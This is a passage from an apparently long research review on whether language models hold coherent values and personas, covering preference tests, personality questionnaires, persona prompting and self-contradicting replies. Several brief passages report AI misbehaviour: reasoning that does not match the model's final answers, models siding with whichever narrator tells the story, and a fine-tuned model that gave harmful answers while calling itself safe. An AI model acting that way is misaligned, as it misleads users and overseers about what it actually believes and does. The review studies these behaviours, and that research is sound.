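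These results are compatible with the flips that others found. A model that always picks the first option appears to choose each option 50% of the time when the two orders are combined, so its inconsistency is counted as indifference. A correlation over 500 very different outcomes can also stay high even if the model reverses many close choices. Similarly, when Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased six standard knowledge and reasoning tests in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the scores of 34 models fell significantly, but the models' ranking barely changed.

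Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4o values human lives unequally across countries. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues had the same model compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They concluded that the way the questions were asked had largely created the preference. But both results could accurately describe GPT-4o, since a person who says that all lives are equal may still lean one way when made to choose.

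Forced choices also cannot show how much a preference matters. In the formula, a utility gap of 0.1 gives a 99% chance of choosing the higher-utility outcome if each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.03, while a gap of 1 gives only an 84% chance if each has a standard deviation of 0.7. A nearly indifferent model that breaks ties the same way every time will appear to have a strong preference.

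Coherent preferences also don't show that a model has one persona. If three equally likely personas rank three outcomes in the orders x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, then in separate conversations the model will prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each two thirds of the time. Coherent personas can therefore together produce a cycle. Large models rarely show cycles, which is evidence against a mixture like this one, but not against a mixture whose personas mostly agree, as nearly all characters do in preferring a kayak to an asteroid.

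In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, making an outcome better should never make the model choose it less often.

On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both settings, so larger models were not always more coherent. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

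This is good evidence against perfectly ordered preferences, but a single small dip fails a sequence, and most sequences came close to rising steadily. A flat sequence passes, so a model that always rejects an outcome, however attractive, counts as coherent. Opus 4.6's average curves were quite flat, which may have helped its score. The only base model in the test passed 10.1% of sequences, although a steadily rising curve fitted its answers as closely as it fitted those of the best chat models. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from probabilities, which rarely tie, so almost any fluctuation would count as a failure. Small fluctuations have only a small effect on Moore's measure, which may be why base models did well on it.

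Ajayi and colleagues also found more failures on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of species. They suggest that the models are faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training data, much as Andreas's network reproduced authors who contradicted themselves. This is plausible, but their final set of outcomes included only one about religion and three about personal freedom.

### What the 2026 tests add

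Simple rewording seems to rarely change newer models' answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased moral scenarios. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. But ten pairs is a very small sample. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still match on at least nine of ten about 24% of the time.

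Larger changes to how a dilemma is presented can still change a model's answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) analysed 129,156 verdicts on everyday dilemmas by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, superficial edits left the verdict unchanged but a change in the narrator's point of view reversed it. Changing the narrator is more than a paraphrase, since a reader may reasonably discount a self-serving account. The unstable verdicts were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and models reversed their verdicts more often on dilemmas where they also gave varying answers to an identical prompt. This suggests that many reversals occur because the dilemma is a close call, rather than because the model switches between characters with firm and opposite views.

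The highest contradiction rates come from smaller models. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models, with 7 to 20 billion weights, to reason as a deontologist (judging acts by rules), a utilitarian (by consequences) or a virtue ethicist (by character). They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs within each school. Up to 78% of pairs contained a contradiction, depending on the scenario and the school. However, the prompts varied the moral tension slightly as well as the wording, so some of the differences may have been appropriate. Also, a model that reasons badly as a deontologist may still have a clear idea of what a deontologist is.

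A model can give the same moral verdict when the options are reordered and still take its moral view from the user. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards it gave to its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But when each side of a conflict told the story in turn, the model sided with the narrator at nearly the same rate, 45.3% before training and 44.0% after. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the two rates to 2.1% and 26.8%. Arbitrary examples also made the model less sensitive to option order, but did not stop it from siding with the narrator.

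Some sensitivity to wording has nothing to do with values. Faghih and colleagues asked 13 models paraphrased factual and mathematical questions at a temperature of zero. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case 47% of the sets of paraphrases got conflicting answers. Models often got one version of a question wrong and at least one other version right, so they had the knowledge but didn't reliably retrieve it. The same weakness would make even a model with a single coherent character change its answers to reworded value questions. Before attributing such changes to character, a tester should check how often the model changes its answers to reworded factual questions of similar difficulty.

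### Random errors and incoherent characters

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also studied inconsistent answers to tasks, but for a different reason. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran each task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

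Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their error-incoherence). Harder questions take more reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain this pattern. When the researchers divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence.

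In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but equal or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a function. Bigger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it steadily.

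A model's error-incoherence can rise even as its results become less erratic. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The mean squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, equals p. If the model improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

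The measure also needs a correct answer, as Hägele and colleagues point out, and many questions about values have none. The wording-sensitive and undecided models both express support 70% of the time, so both have an error-incoherence of 0.7 if the tester decides that support is correct and 0.3 if the tester decides that opposition is. The score changes with the tester's decision even though the models' behaviour doesn't, and it doesn't distinguish the two models in either case.

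Variance in task errors is therefore a poor guide to character. An honest, careful chemist who cannot solve a problem may guess differently each time, and a model enacting such a persona would do the same. A model could also make the same arithmetic mistakes every time while holding contradictory moral views.

In an experiment that comes closer to testing character, Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from some of the safety questions and let the models reply freely. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected. The researchers had no target answer to compare the replies against, so they measured only how far apart the replies were in a numerical representation of their meaning. They found that the spread grew with the length of the reasoning. But two replies can be far apart because they give different reasons for the same attitude.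 To find out whether the character had changed, someone would have to classify the attitude in each reply and then ask further questions in the same conversation.

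## Checking whether a model's traits fit together

A model could answer every rewording of a question the same way and still have traits that no single person would combine. To look for this, researchers give models the questionnaires psychologists use to measure personality and values, and check whether the scores go together as they do in people. But psychologists designed these questionnaires to tell one person from another, so a score may mean something different for a model than for a person, or nothing at all.

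Many personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). The respondent rates short statements, called items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A trait's score is the average rating of its items.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Because some people agree with almost anything, questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. The scorer turns an answer of x on such an item into 6 − x. For example, a very short test of extraversion might pair "I am outgoing" with the reverse-keyed "I am reserved".

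| | "I am outgoing" | "I am reserved" | After reversal | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing person | 5 | 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Reserved person | 1 | 5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Person in between | 3 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| Model that agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 5 and 1 | 3 |

A model that strongly agrees with every item gets the same score as a person who falls between the two extremes. On a longer questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, it would score 3 on all five traits and look unusually average, even though its answers describe someone both very outgoing and very reserved, both anxious and calm, which no person is. If three quarters of the items were ordinary, it would score 4 on every trait, including agreeableness and neuroticism.

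Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this tendency by subtracting a respondent's average on the reverse-keyed items, after reversal, from their average on the ordinary items. A model that always answered 5 would score 4. In a sample of just over a million people, the average was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored up to 1.5. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the tendency may come from training on human ratings, if the raters preferred models that agreed with them.

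When a model tends to agree with test items, a tester needs to check the individual items before interpreting a middling score. The tendency doesn't show that the model lacks a coherent character, since it may have more to do with rating scales than with extraversion.

### What factor analysis can show

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why answers to different items rise and fall together across people. In its simplest form,

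X = λW + ε,

where X is a person's answers, W is their hidden traits, λ holds the loadings (how strongly each item reflects each trait) and ε is everything else. In human answers to the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, each item loads mainly on one of five factors, and the reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the same questionnaire while the models played 100 briefly described characters, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. None of the models reproduced the five groups of items. GPT-4 partly separated the ordinary items from the reverse-keyed ones, and the other two barely did. Yet GPT-4 scored 0.92 and Llama 2 scored 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability that rises when the items for one trait move together. People scored 0.87. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*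 (2023) had used reliability as one of several checks on whether such questionnaires are valid for models. The later result shows that a model can pass that check while its answers have the wrong overall structure.

The contrast with people is weaker than it first appears. Researchers usually want a score of at least 0.95 on a common index of how well the five-factor model fits. GPT-4 scored 0.58 at best, but people scored only 0.71, on a different Big Five questionnaire. The character descriptions were also so thin that the models had to make up most of the traits, such as whether a vegan in marketing is anxious or calm.

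Factor structure describes a population, so one person who fills in the same form a hundred times doesn't have any. When Sühr and colleagues left out the characters, most answers did not vary at all, even at higher temperatures, leaving nothing to analyse. The missing five factors are therefore weak evidence about the Assistant. They show that models of 2023, when asked to be many different people, did not differ from one role to the next the way people differ from each other. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) treat as separate questions whether Big Five questionnaires describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether they reflect internal factors like those in people.

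### Unstable scores and weak links to behaviour

How stable a model's scores look depends on what the tester changes. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) collected over two million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. Reordering the questions could shift the scores considerably, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting a model reason first, or see its earlier answers, sometimes made the scores more variable. *CAPE* (2025) found that question order made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo but changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when all the questions about one trait were grouped together.

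*PTCBENCH* (2026), by contrast, reports stable scores when models took the test five times under neutral conditions. The scores changed when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described an event. These findings are compatible, since repeating a prompt is a much weaker test than changing one. A standard deviation of 0.3 would also rarely turn a strongly agreeable model into a disagreeable one, although it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes that models have a "distributed" personality instead of fixed traits. This resembles a mixture of characters, although a single erratic character could produce equally volatile scores.

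A model's scores can be very stable and still inaccurate. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a standard eating disorder questionnaire in 50 runs. For five of the models, the scores typically varied by only 2–4% of their average, and 30% of the combinations of item and test condition got the same answer every time. But the simulated patients scored as more ill than the published cases they were based on, so the models were consistently playing an exaggerated version of the character.

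Stable scores would be more useful if they predicted what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) first compared six small base models with the chat models made from them. The chat models' self-ratings varied less on four of the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Their traits also fitted together better. For example, chat models that rated themselves more conscientious and less neurotic also reported more self-regulation, much as people do.

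Han and colleagues then gave 12 chat models tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing gains from good cards against losses from bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, to see whether it would give in. The other tasks measured stereotyping and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% ran in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance.

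This part of the study is a poor test of whether a model has one character, because the researchers estimated the links within each model, using repeated runs with slightly different prompts and temperatures. Suppose a model had a fixed agreeableness of 4.5, and its scores ranged from 4.4 to 4.6 because of sampling noise. Those small differences should not predict how the model behaves, so a perfectly coherent character would do no better than chance.

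A second experiment avoids the problem by changing the trait on purpose. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-ratings clearly distinguished them from models without the instruction, but their willingness to give in to users barely did. Models told to have strong self-regulation described themselves that way but took about as many risks as before. This is better evidence that a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour, as it did in the fine-tuned model that gave harmful answers but identified with the safe system.

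The gap between self-rating and behaviour could still have more than one explanation. The two may be separate dispositions, so that a prompt changes only one of them. Or the model may have noisy access to an agreeable character, enacting it well on a questionnaire and badly in a card game. Developers also train chat models not to flatter users, and that training may affect behaviour more than a line in the prompt does. And an agreeable person can be warm to others without changing their mind about a moral dilemma.

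### Values with and without an assigned character

Values offer a clearer test than personality traits because psychologists have a more detailed account of which values go together. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, 19 basic values lie on a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For instance, someone who cares about independence will probably also care about novelty, and care less about conformity. Researchers have found this pattern in hundreds of samples of people.

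Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested six models in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* using a questionnaire with 57 items, three for each value. The models rated how similar they were to the people described in the questionnaire, answering all the items in one go. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire. The other prompts told the model to answer as a person with a given name, as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character it had written itself, or as a person who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The researchers call this last prompt a value anchor. They ran each prompt 300 times.

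They then calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the runs and drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together. They rotated and shifted this map to line up with one made from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances between matching points. This sum is the misfit, and 0 would be a perfect match. The table gives the misfit for four of the models at a temperature of 0.7.

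| | Basic | Name | Age, job and hobby | Self-written character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The value anchor gave the best or nearly the best match in every model because naming one value also changed the ratings of the others. Ratings were high for values next to the anchor on the circle and low for values opposite it, roughly following a sine wave around the circle.

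A short calculation shows how this produces the human pattern. Suppose a character anchored at angle φ rates a value at angle θ as cos(θ − φ) above or below the character's average. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation across characters between values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is

average of cos(θ₁ − φ) cos(θ₂ − φ) / average of cos²(θ₁ − φ) = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at about 0.95 and values on opposite sides at almost −1. Real answers are noisier, but the map would still be a circle. The pattern therefore requires each character to hold compatible values and the characters to differ in which values they hold. The models made each character's values compatible, but the differences between characters came from the anchors the researchers assigned.

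This changes how we should interpret the failure of the basic prompt. Rozen and colleagues report that the basic prompt led either to almost no variation between runs or to conflicting answers on items about the same value, and they conclude that models are not individuals with coherent priorities. The conflicting answers support that conclusion, but a single settled character would also produce almost no variation, and without variation there are no correlations to find. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this kind of testing, describes the usual profile as prosocial and superficially coherent, which would fit a model that answers as the Assistant each time.

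The success of the value anchors is harder to explain if a model's values are separate dispositions, because telling a model to care about rules should then raise its rating for obeying rules and barely change its rating for excitement. Noisy access explains the result more easily. On this account, the model has learned which values belong together in a character, but the basic prompt has it rate how similar a described person is to "you" without specifying who "you" is. A mixture also explains the result, since the anchor would shift weight towards personas that hold the named value, and the ratings would reflect those personas' other values too.

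However, the results from the basic prompt do rule out one kind of mixture. If a model drew a different, humanlike persona for each conversation, each set of 57 answers would come from one persona, so the model's values should correlate as they do in people, even without an anchor. Any mixture must therefore draw the same persona most of the time or change persona partway through the questionnaire.

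The models might have been applying what they had read about psychology, without enacting anyone. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) looked at whether assigned values also affect other answers. They gave seven models short descriptions of people who hold one of ten values, then asked over five million questions, including which charities the person would support, how they would divide money in a charity game and how often they do various everyday things. The links between values and these behaviours resembled those in human studies, with an average correlation of 0.59 between the two sets of links.

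In another condition, the models saw a values questionnaire supposedly filled in by someone with those values, instead of a description. The correlation fell to 0.42. This is a little surprising, because a completed questionnaire contains more detail than the two-sentence description. The drop suggests that the models had trouble working out the character from the answers, which would be a failure of selection. But most of these behaviours were also self-reports, so the result doesn't conflict with what Han and colleagues found in tasks.

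An assigned character's values can also fit together on one occasion but change by the next. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured whether simulated people kept their rank relative to one another on each value after conversations about different topics. All the models were less stable than people, even though the comparison method favoured the models.

### Assigning characters with clashing traits

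A value anchor names one trait and leaves the model to fill in compatible ones. Researchers can make the task harder by naming two traits that rarely occur together. Liu and colleagues did this with the incongruous personas described earlier, which pair a group with a stance that is, roughly, less common in that group than among all survey respondents. They used three pairs of groups (liberals and conservatives, Black and white Americans, men and women). For each pair, they picked 20 relevant stances on which the two groups differed most. Each model then wrote 50 statements for each persona.

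On average, the models took the assigned stance 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas. The political gap described earlier was the largest, while the gaps for race and gender were 7.9 and 4.7 points. Naming a group that fitted the stance made almost no difference, perhaps because the models already succeeded so often with no group named (91.6% of the time for political stances). GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most successful model overall and had almost no gap for race and none for gender, but its political score still fell from 100% to 83.5%. Its statements for a given persona were also the most similar to one another.

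The gap depends both on how tightly a model ties traits together and on how much weight it gives to its instructions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of one group and 30% of another hold a stance, and that the model treats an instruction to take the stance as evidence that multiplies the odds by 5.3. It would take the stance 92.5% of the time for the first group and 69% for the second. If the instruction multiplied the odds by 50, the figures would be 99% and 96%. The gap would shrink from more than 23 points to about 4, even though the model's starting estimates for the two groups had not changed.

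Post-training may do something like this. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a described person at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how far this shifted a model's choice between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pair made up of a base model and a further trained version of it. They also tried to predict the effects in the trained model from those in the base model.

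Multiplying every effect by the same number accounted for 64–79% of the trained effects, measured by their squared size. Using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points on new questions. So training seems to have changed the overall strength of a model's response to personas much more than its response to any particular attribute. There were exceptions, such as one model in which training strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task. The separate multipliers also transferred poorly to reworded prompts, so estimates of how much each attribute matters may depend on the wording.

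### Traits that nobody assigned

If traits come in bundles, assigning one should change others that the prompt does not mention. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested this in five open models. The researchers assigned the models a mood, an occupation, a political position or a personality, with the personalities covering all 32 combinations of high and low Big Five scores. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single questions and took part in short conversations. The researchers scored the surveys in the standard way and had GPT-4o judge the rest.

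They measured consistency by entropy, divided by its maximum:

−Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n,

where P(x) is the share of responses that show characteristic x and n is the number of possible characteristics. A score of 0 means that every response shows the same characteristic, and 1 means that they are evenly divided. For a trait with two sides, a 95–5 split scores 0.29 and an 80–20 split scores 0.72. When Llama 3.3 70B received a mood, its score for mood was 0.07. The equivalent scores were 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Models found it hardest to be consistently disagreeable or careless.

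The assigned traits affected the characters' other traits. In Qwen2.5 32B, sad characters were more introverted, less conscientious and less open than happy ones. Characters on the economic right and those with authoritarian views were less agreeable than their opposites. Characters in every occupation except economist were extraverted. When neither the prompt nor stereotypes suggested a trait, the models tended to be happy, conscientious, agreeable and open.

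On ordinary questions and in short conversations, the models were not significantly more consistent on the traits they had been given than on other traits. This is partly because the researchers counted a response that revealed nothing about a trait as split evenly between its two sides. That scoring is too harsh, since it would make someone who answers a question about music without mentioning politics look politically inconsistent. The main results also average over the 32 personality combinations, so they don't show whether unusual combinations were harder to play.

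*Modeling Complex Behaviors* found similar spillover in one of the image-and-text models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Telling it to be highly extraverted raised its extraversion from 3.4 to 5.0 on a five-point scale, but also raised its openness from 4.0 to 4.8 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to nearly 4.8. The paper then tested nine pairs of traits at once. In most pairs, both traits moved in the intended direction and were about as strong as when the model was given only one, or slightly weaker. However, the researchers favoured pairs that fit together reasonably well, so these results provide little evidence about traits that clash. Big Five traits can also be combined through the weights instead of the prompt, by merging models trained on different traits.

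Spillover can also have a simpler cause than the model taking on a character. People tend to admire extraversion, openness and agreeableness, so a model might just be shifting towards the more admired end of every trait. Han and colleagues found some evidence against this. Prompts for strong self-regulation were associated with much higher conscientiousness but lower agreeableness and openness, which are also desirable. However, their analysis compared each trait while holding the others constant, so average agreeableness may not have fallen.

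### Playing a thousand people at once

A model might play each character convincingly but still make its characters too similar, or different in too few ways. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics, hobbies and criminal record, and had eight models answer a Big Five questionnaire as each persona. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

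To measure coverage, they drew a neighbourhood around each real person's set of answers and counted how many neighbourhoods contained at least one simulated person. Coverage ranged from 6% to 80% across the models. They also estimated the number of independent ways in which the answers vary, which was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The eighth, a role-play model from MiniMax, reached 22.3 but had only 6% coverage, so its characters varied in ways that people do not. Adding more personas barely improved the results.

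The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. Where the rank correlation between assigned and measured traits exceeded 0.9, the "high" personas scored on average more than six standard deviations above the "low" ones. In Qwen3 32B the gap was 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists would already call a gap of 2 huge.

That benchmark is a little unfair because it comes mostly from comparisons between groups that overlap a great deal, such as men and women. If people were sorted by their extraversion scores, the top and bottom thirds of a bell-shaped distribution would differ by about 4.1 standard deviations. The more faithful models still go well beyond that, so they do seem to produce caricatures.

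In most models, the simulated people also formed tighter clusters than real people. These clusters more likely come from the prompts than from the distinct personas of the separable-character picture. The prompts gave each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait, so a model that followed the labels closely would produce clusters even if it could play every level in between. A better test would assign levels from a continuous scale and check whether the answers still clustered.

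Collapse also varied by task. CoSER-Llama-8B, which was fine-tuned on literary characters, chose the neutral answer for 84% of the personality items, yet it used the full scale more evenly than any other model when judging moral scenarios. In those scenarios, a persona's politics explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned gender 89% of the time and social class only 23% of the time. These models, with 26 attributes to keep track of, often seemed to ignore the persona's group altogether, whereas Liu's models had relied too heavily on group stereotypes.

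Persona collapse is therefore mostly evidence of noisy access, in which a model loses much of a detailed description and exaggerates the rest. It isn't evidence about clashing traits, because Xiao and colleagues removed 856 of their 2,000 initial combinations for being incomplete or internally inconsistent. All eight models were open-weight or specialised role-play systems, so the strongest general models may do better.

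### Bundled or recombined

A pull towards stereotypes suggests that a model has learned traits in bundles, but those bundles may not be characters. A model would show the same pull if it had learned only that "liberal" and "cut military spending" often appear in the same documents. The value anchors are stronger evidence of characters, because one instruction shifted a whole circle of values in the right proportions, but a detailed enough set of associations could also produce that shift.

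When a model succeeds at playing an unusual combination of traits, this suggests that it can combine traits in new ways. That counts against the strong form of the separable-character picture, since a model with only a fixed stock of characters could not play a new one. But few of the combinations in these experiments are rare enough to show this. Many liberals support higher military spending, and some of them write about it, so a model may have learned that character whole. To show recombination, a tester would need a pair of traits that almost no author or fictional character has had.

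Even then, the tester should look beyond the two traits in the prompt. Suppose a model scores 4.0 for kindness by default, 2.5 when it plays a ruthless negotiator and 4.5 when it plays a hospice volunteer. If the effects of the two roles add, it should score 4.0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 when it plays a ruthless negotiator who volunteers at a hospice. Either separate dispositions or a blend of two stereotypes would produce this score.

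A model that had worked out what such a person might be like could also average 3.0, but by being harsh in negotiations and gentle with patients. It might also add something that neither label implies, such as a dead parent or a habit of keeping the two lives secret. Kunda and her co-authors found that people add such details when they combine surprising descriptions, as with the Harvard-educated carpenter. If the same added detail appeared in a survey, an essay and a conversation, each prompted with only the two labels, it would be good evidence that the model had built a coherent character from parts it had not seen together.

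## Contradictions and changes of character within one conversation

A contradiction within a single reply is harder to excuse than one between two conversations, because the model can refer to what it has just written. *The persona selection model* describes a case in which a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning before the reply, the model worked out the sum and concluded that the equation was correct. In the reply itself, it first called the equation incorrect, called it correct in the next line, apologised for the confusion and ended by confirming that the equation was true.

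The reply contradicts both the reasoning and itself. The contradiction with the reasoning matters only if the reasoning belongs to the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models treat such text as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps simulate the Assistant. The contradiction within the reply is a problem either way, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that people online don't often reverse themselves like this over a simple fact.

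Only the opening "No" needs explaining, because a model can't delete a word it has already written, and an honest, knowledgeable character who had just given a wrong answer would probably correct it and apologise. The quick correction is also some evidence against a mixture of characters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives 95% of the weight to a knowledgeable Assistant who wrongly rejects a true sum 1% of the time, and 5% to a contrarian who does so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one wrong "No" raises the contrarian's weight to about 83%, so the rest of the reply should usually be wrong too. Haiku's reply looks more like a slip by one character than a second character appearing, though we can't tell from one transcript which is more common.

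### An actor with inconsistent directions

Marks and colleagues attribute the "No" to a strong bias towards answering no to yes/no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model has learned that the Assistant says no to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but also that the Assistant is helpful and knowledgeable. They suggest that the model then fails to combine these conflicting traits in one realistic character, and they compare it to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions.

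Marks and colleagues use a different analogy for mistakes such as calling 9.11 larger than 9.9 or miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have been unable to write the character any better, perhaps because the author didn't know the boiling point. Or the author may be using the number for something else, such as a coded message to readers. Marks and colleagues count only the coded message as evidence against PSM.

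These analogies suggest different causes. The author who doesn't know when water boils lacks knowledge, whereas even a very good actor can be given an impossible part. Haiku had already got the sum right, so ignorance can't explain its "No", but conflicting directions might.

Such directions could come from post-training. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the people who rate a model's answers disagree with one another, and that one rater's preferences can vary with the prompt or the time of day. Their ratings may therefore give contradictory signals about what the Assistant is like. According to the essay, this should widen the range of personas, so that different prompts bring out different characters. That would explain inconsistency between prompts more easily than a reversal within three lines.

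A more mundane explanation is that the model guesses "No" without doing the sum, because most possible equations of the form X + Y = Z are false. It could have learned this habit without any belief about the Assistant.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Marks and colleagues cite *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which studied similar behaviour in other models. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and put each question to 15 leading models ten times, in separate conversations. They counted a pair as contradictory if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors were in the direction the model generally favoured for that type of question. The share of contradictory pairs ranged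 from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini.

In one pair of questions, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no, as it did in 99% of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave this wrong answer 63% of the time.

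In most of these cases, unlike Haiku's, each reply makes sense by itself. The model usually changed the facts it cited, such as a film's release date, or its style of argument. The closest match to Haiku's case is a rarer pattern that Arcuschin and colleagues call "answer flipping". The model gives the same reasoning and the same final answer to both versions. Since the correct answers are opposite, the final answer in one of the replies must contradict the reasoning before it.

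People also settle on an answer and then look for reasons, so a recognisable character could have written either reply about the salt flat. The whole pattern is harder to attribute to one character, because the bias towards yes or no depended on the property and the comparison in the question. It would be strange for even a contrarian to lean towards yes when asked whether one book is longer than another, and towards no when asked whether one film came out later than another, whatever the facts.

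### When faulty rendering is a real explanation

Faulty rendering is the defence that a model is enacting a coherent persona and making a mess of it. It corresponds to the realization failures described earlier. One can write the probability of an answer y to a question x as

P(y | x) = (1 − ε) p(y | x) + ε q(y | x),

where p is how the persona would answer, ε is how often the rendering fails and q is what the model produces when it does. If a defender of PSM can choose ε and q after seeing the answers, the formula fits anything. It becomes an explanation when ε and q come from other evidence. Suppose a model answers "What is 3 + 5?" correctly 99.9% of the time but opens with "No" in 40% of its replies to "Is 3 + 5 = 8?". Failures of arithmetic would then explain only about 0.1 of the 40 percentage points.

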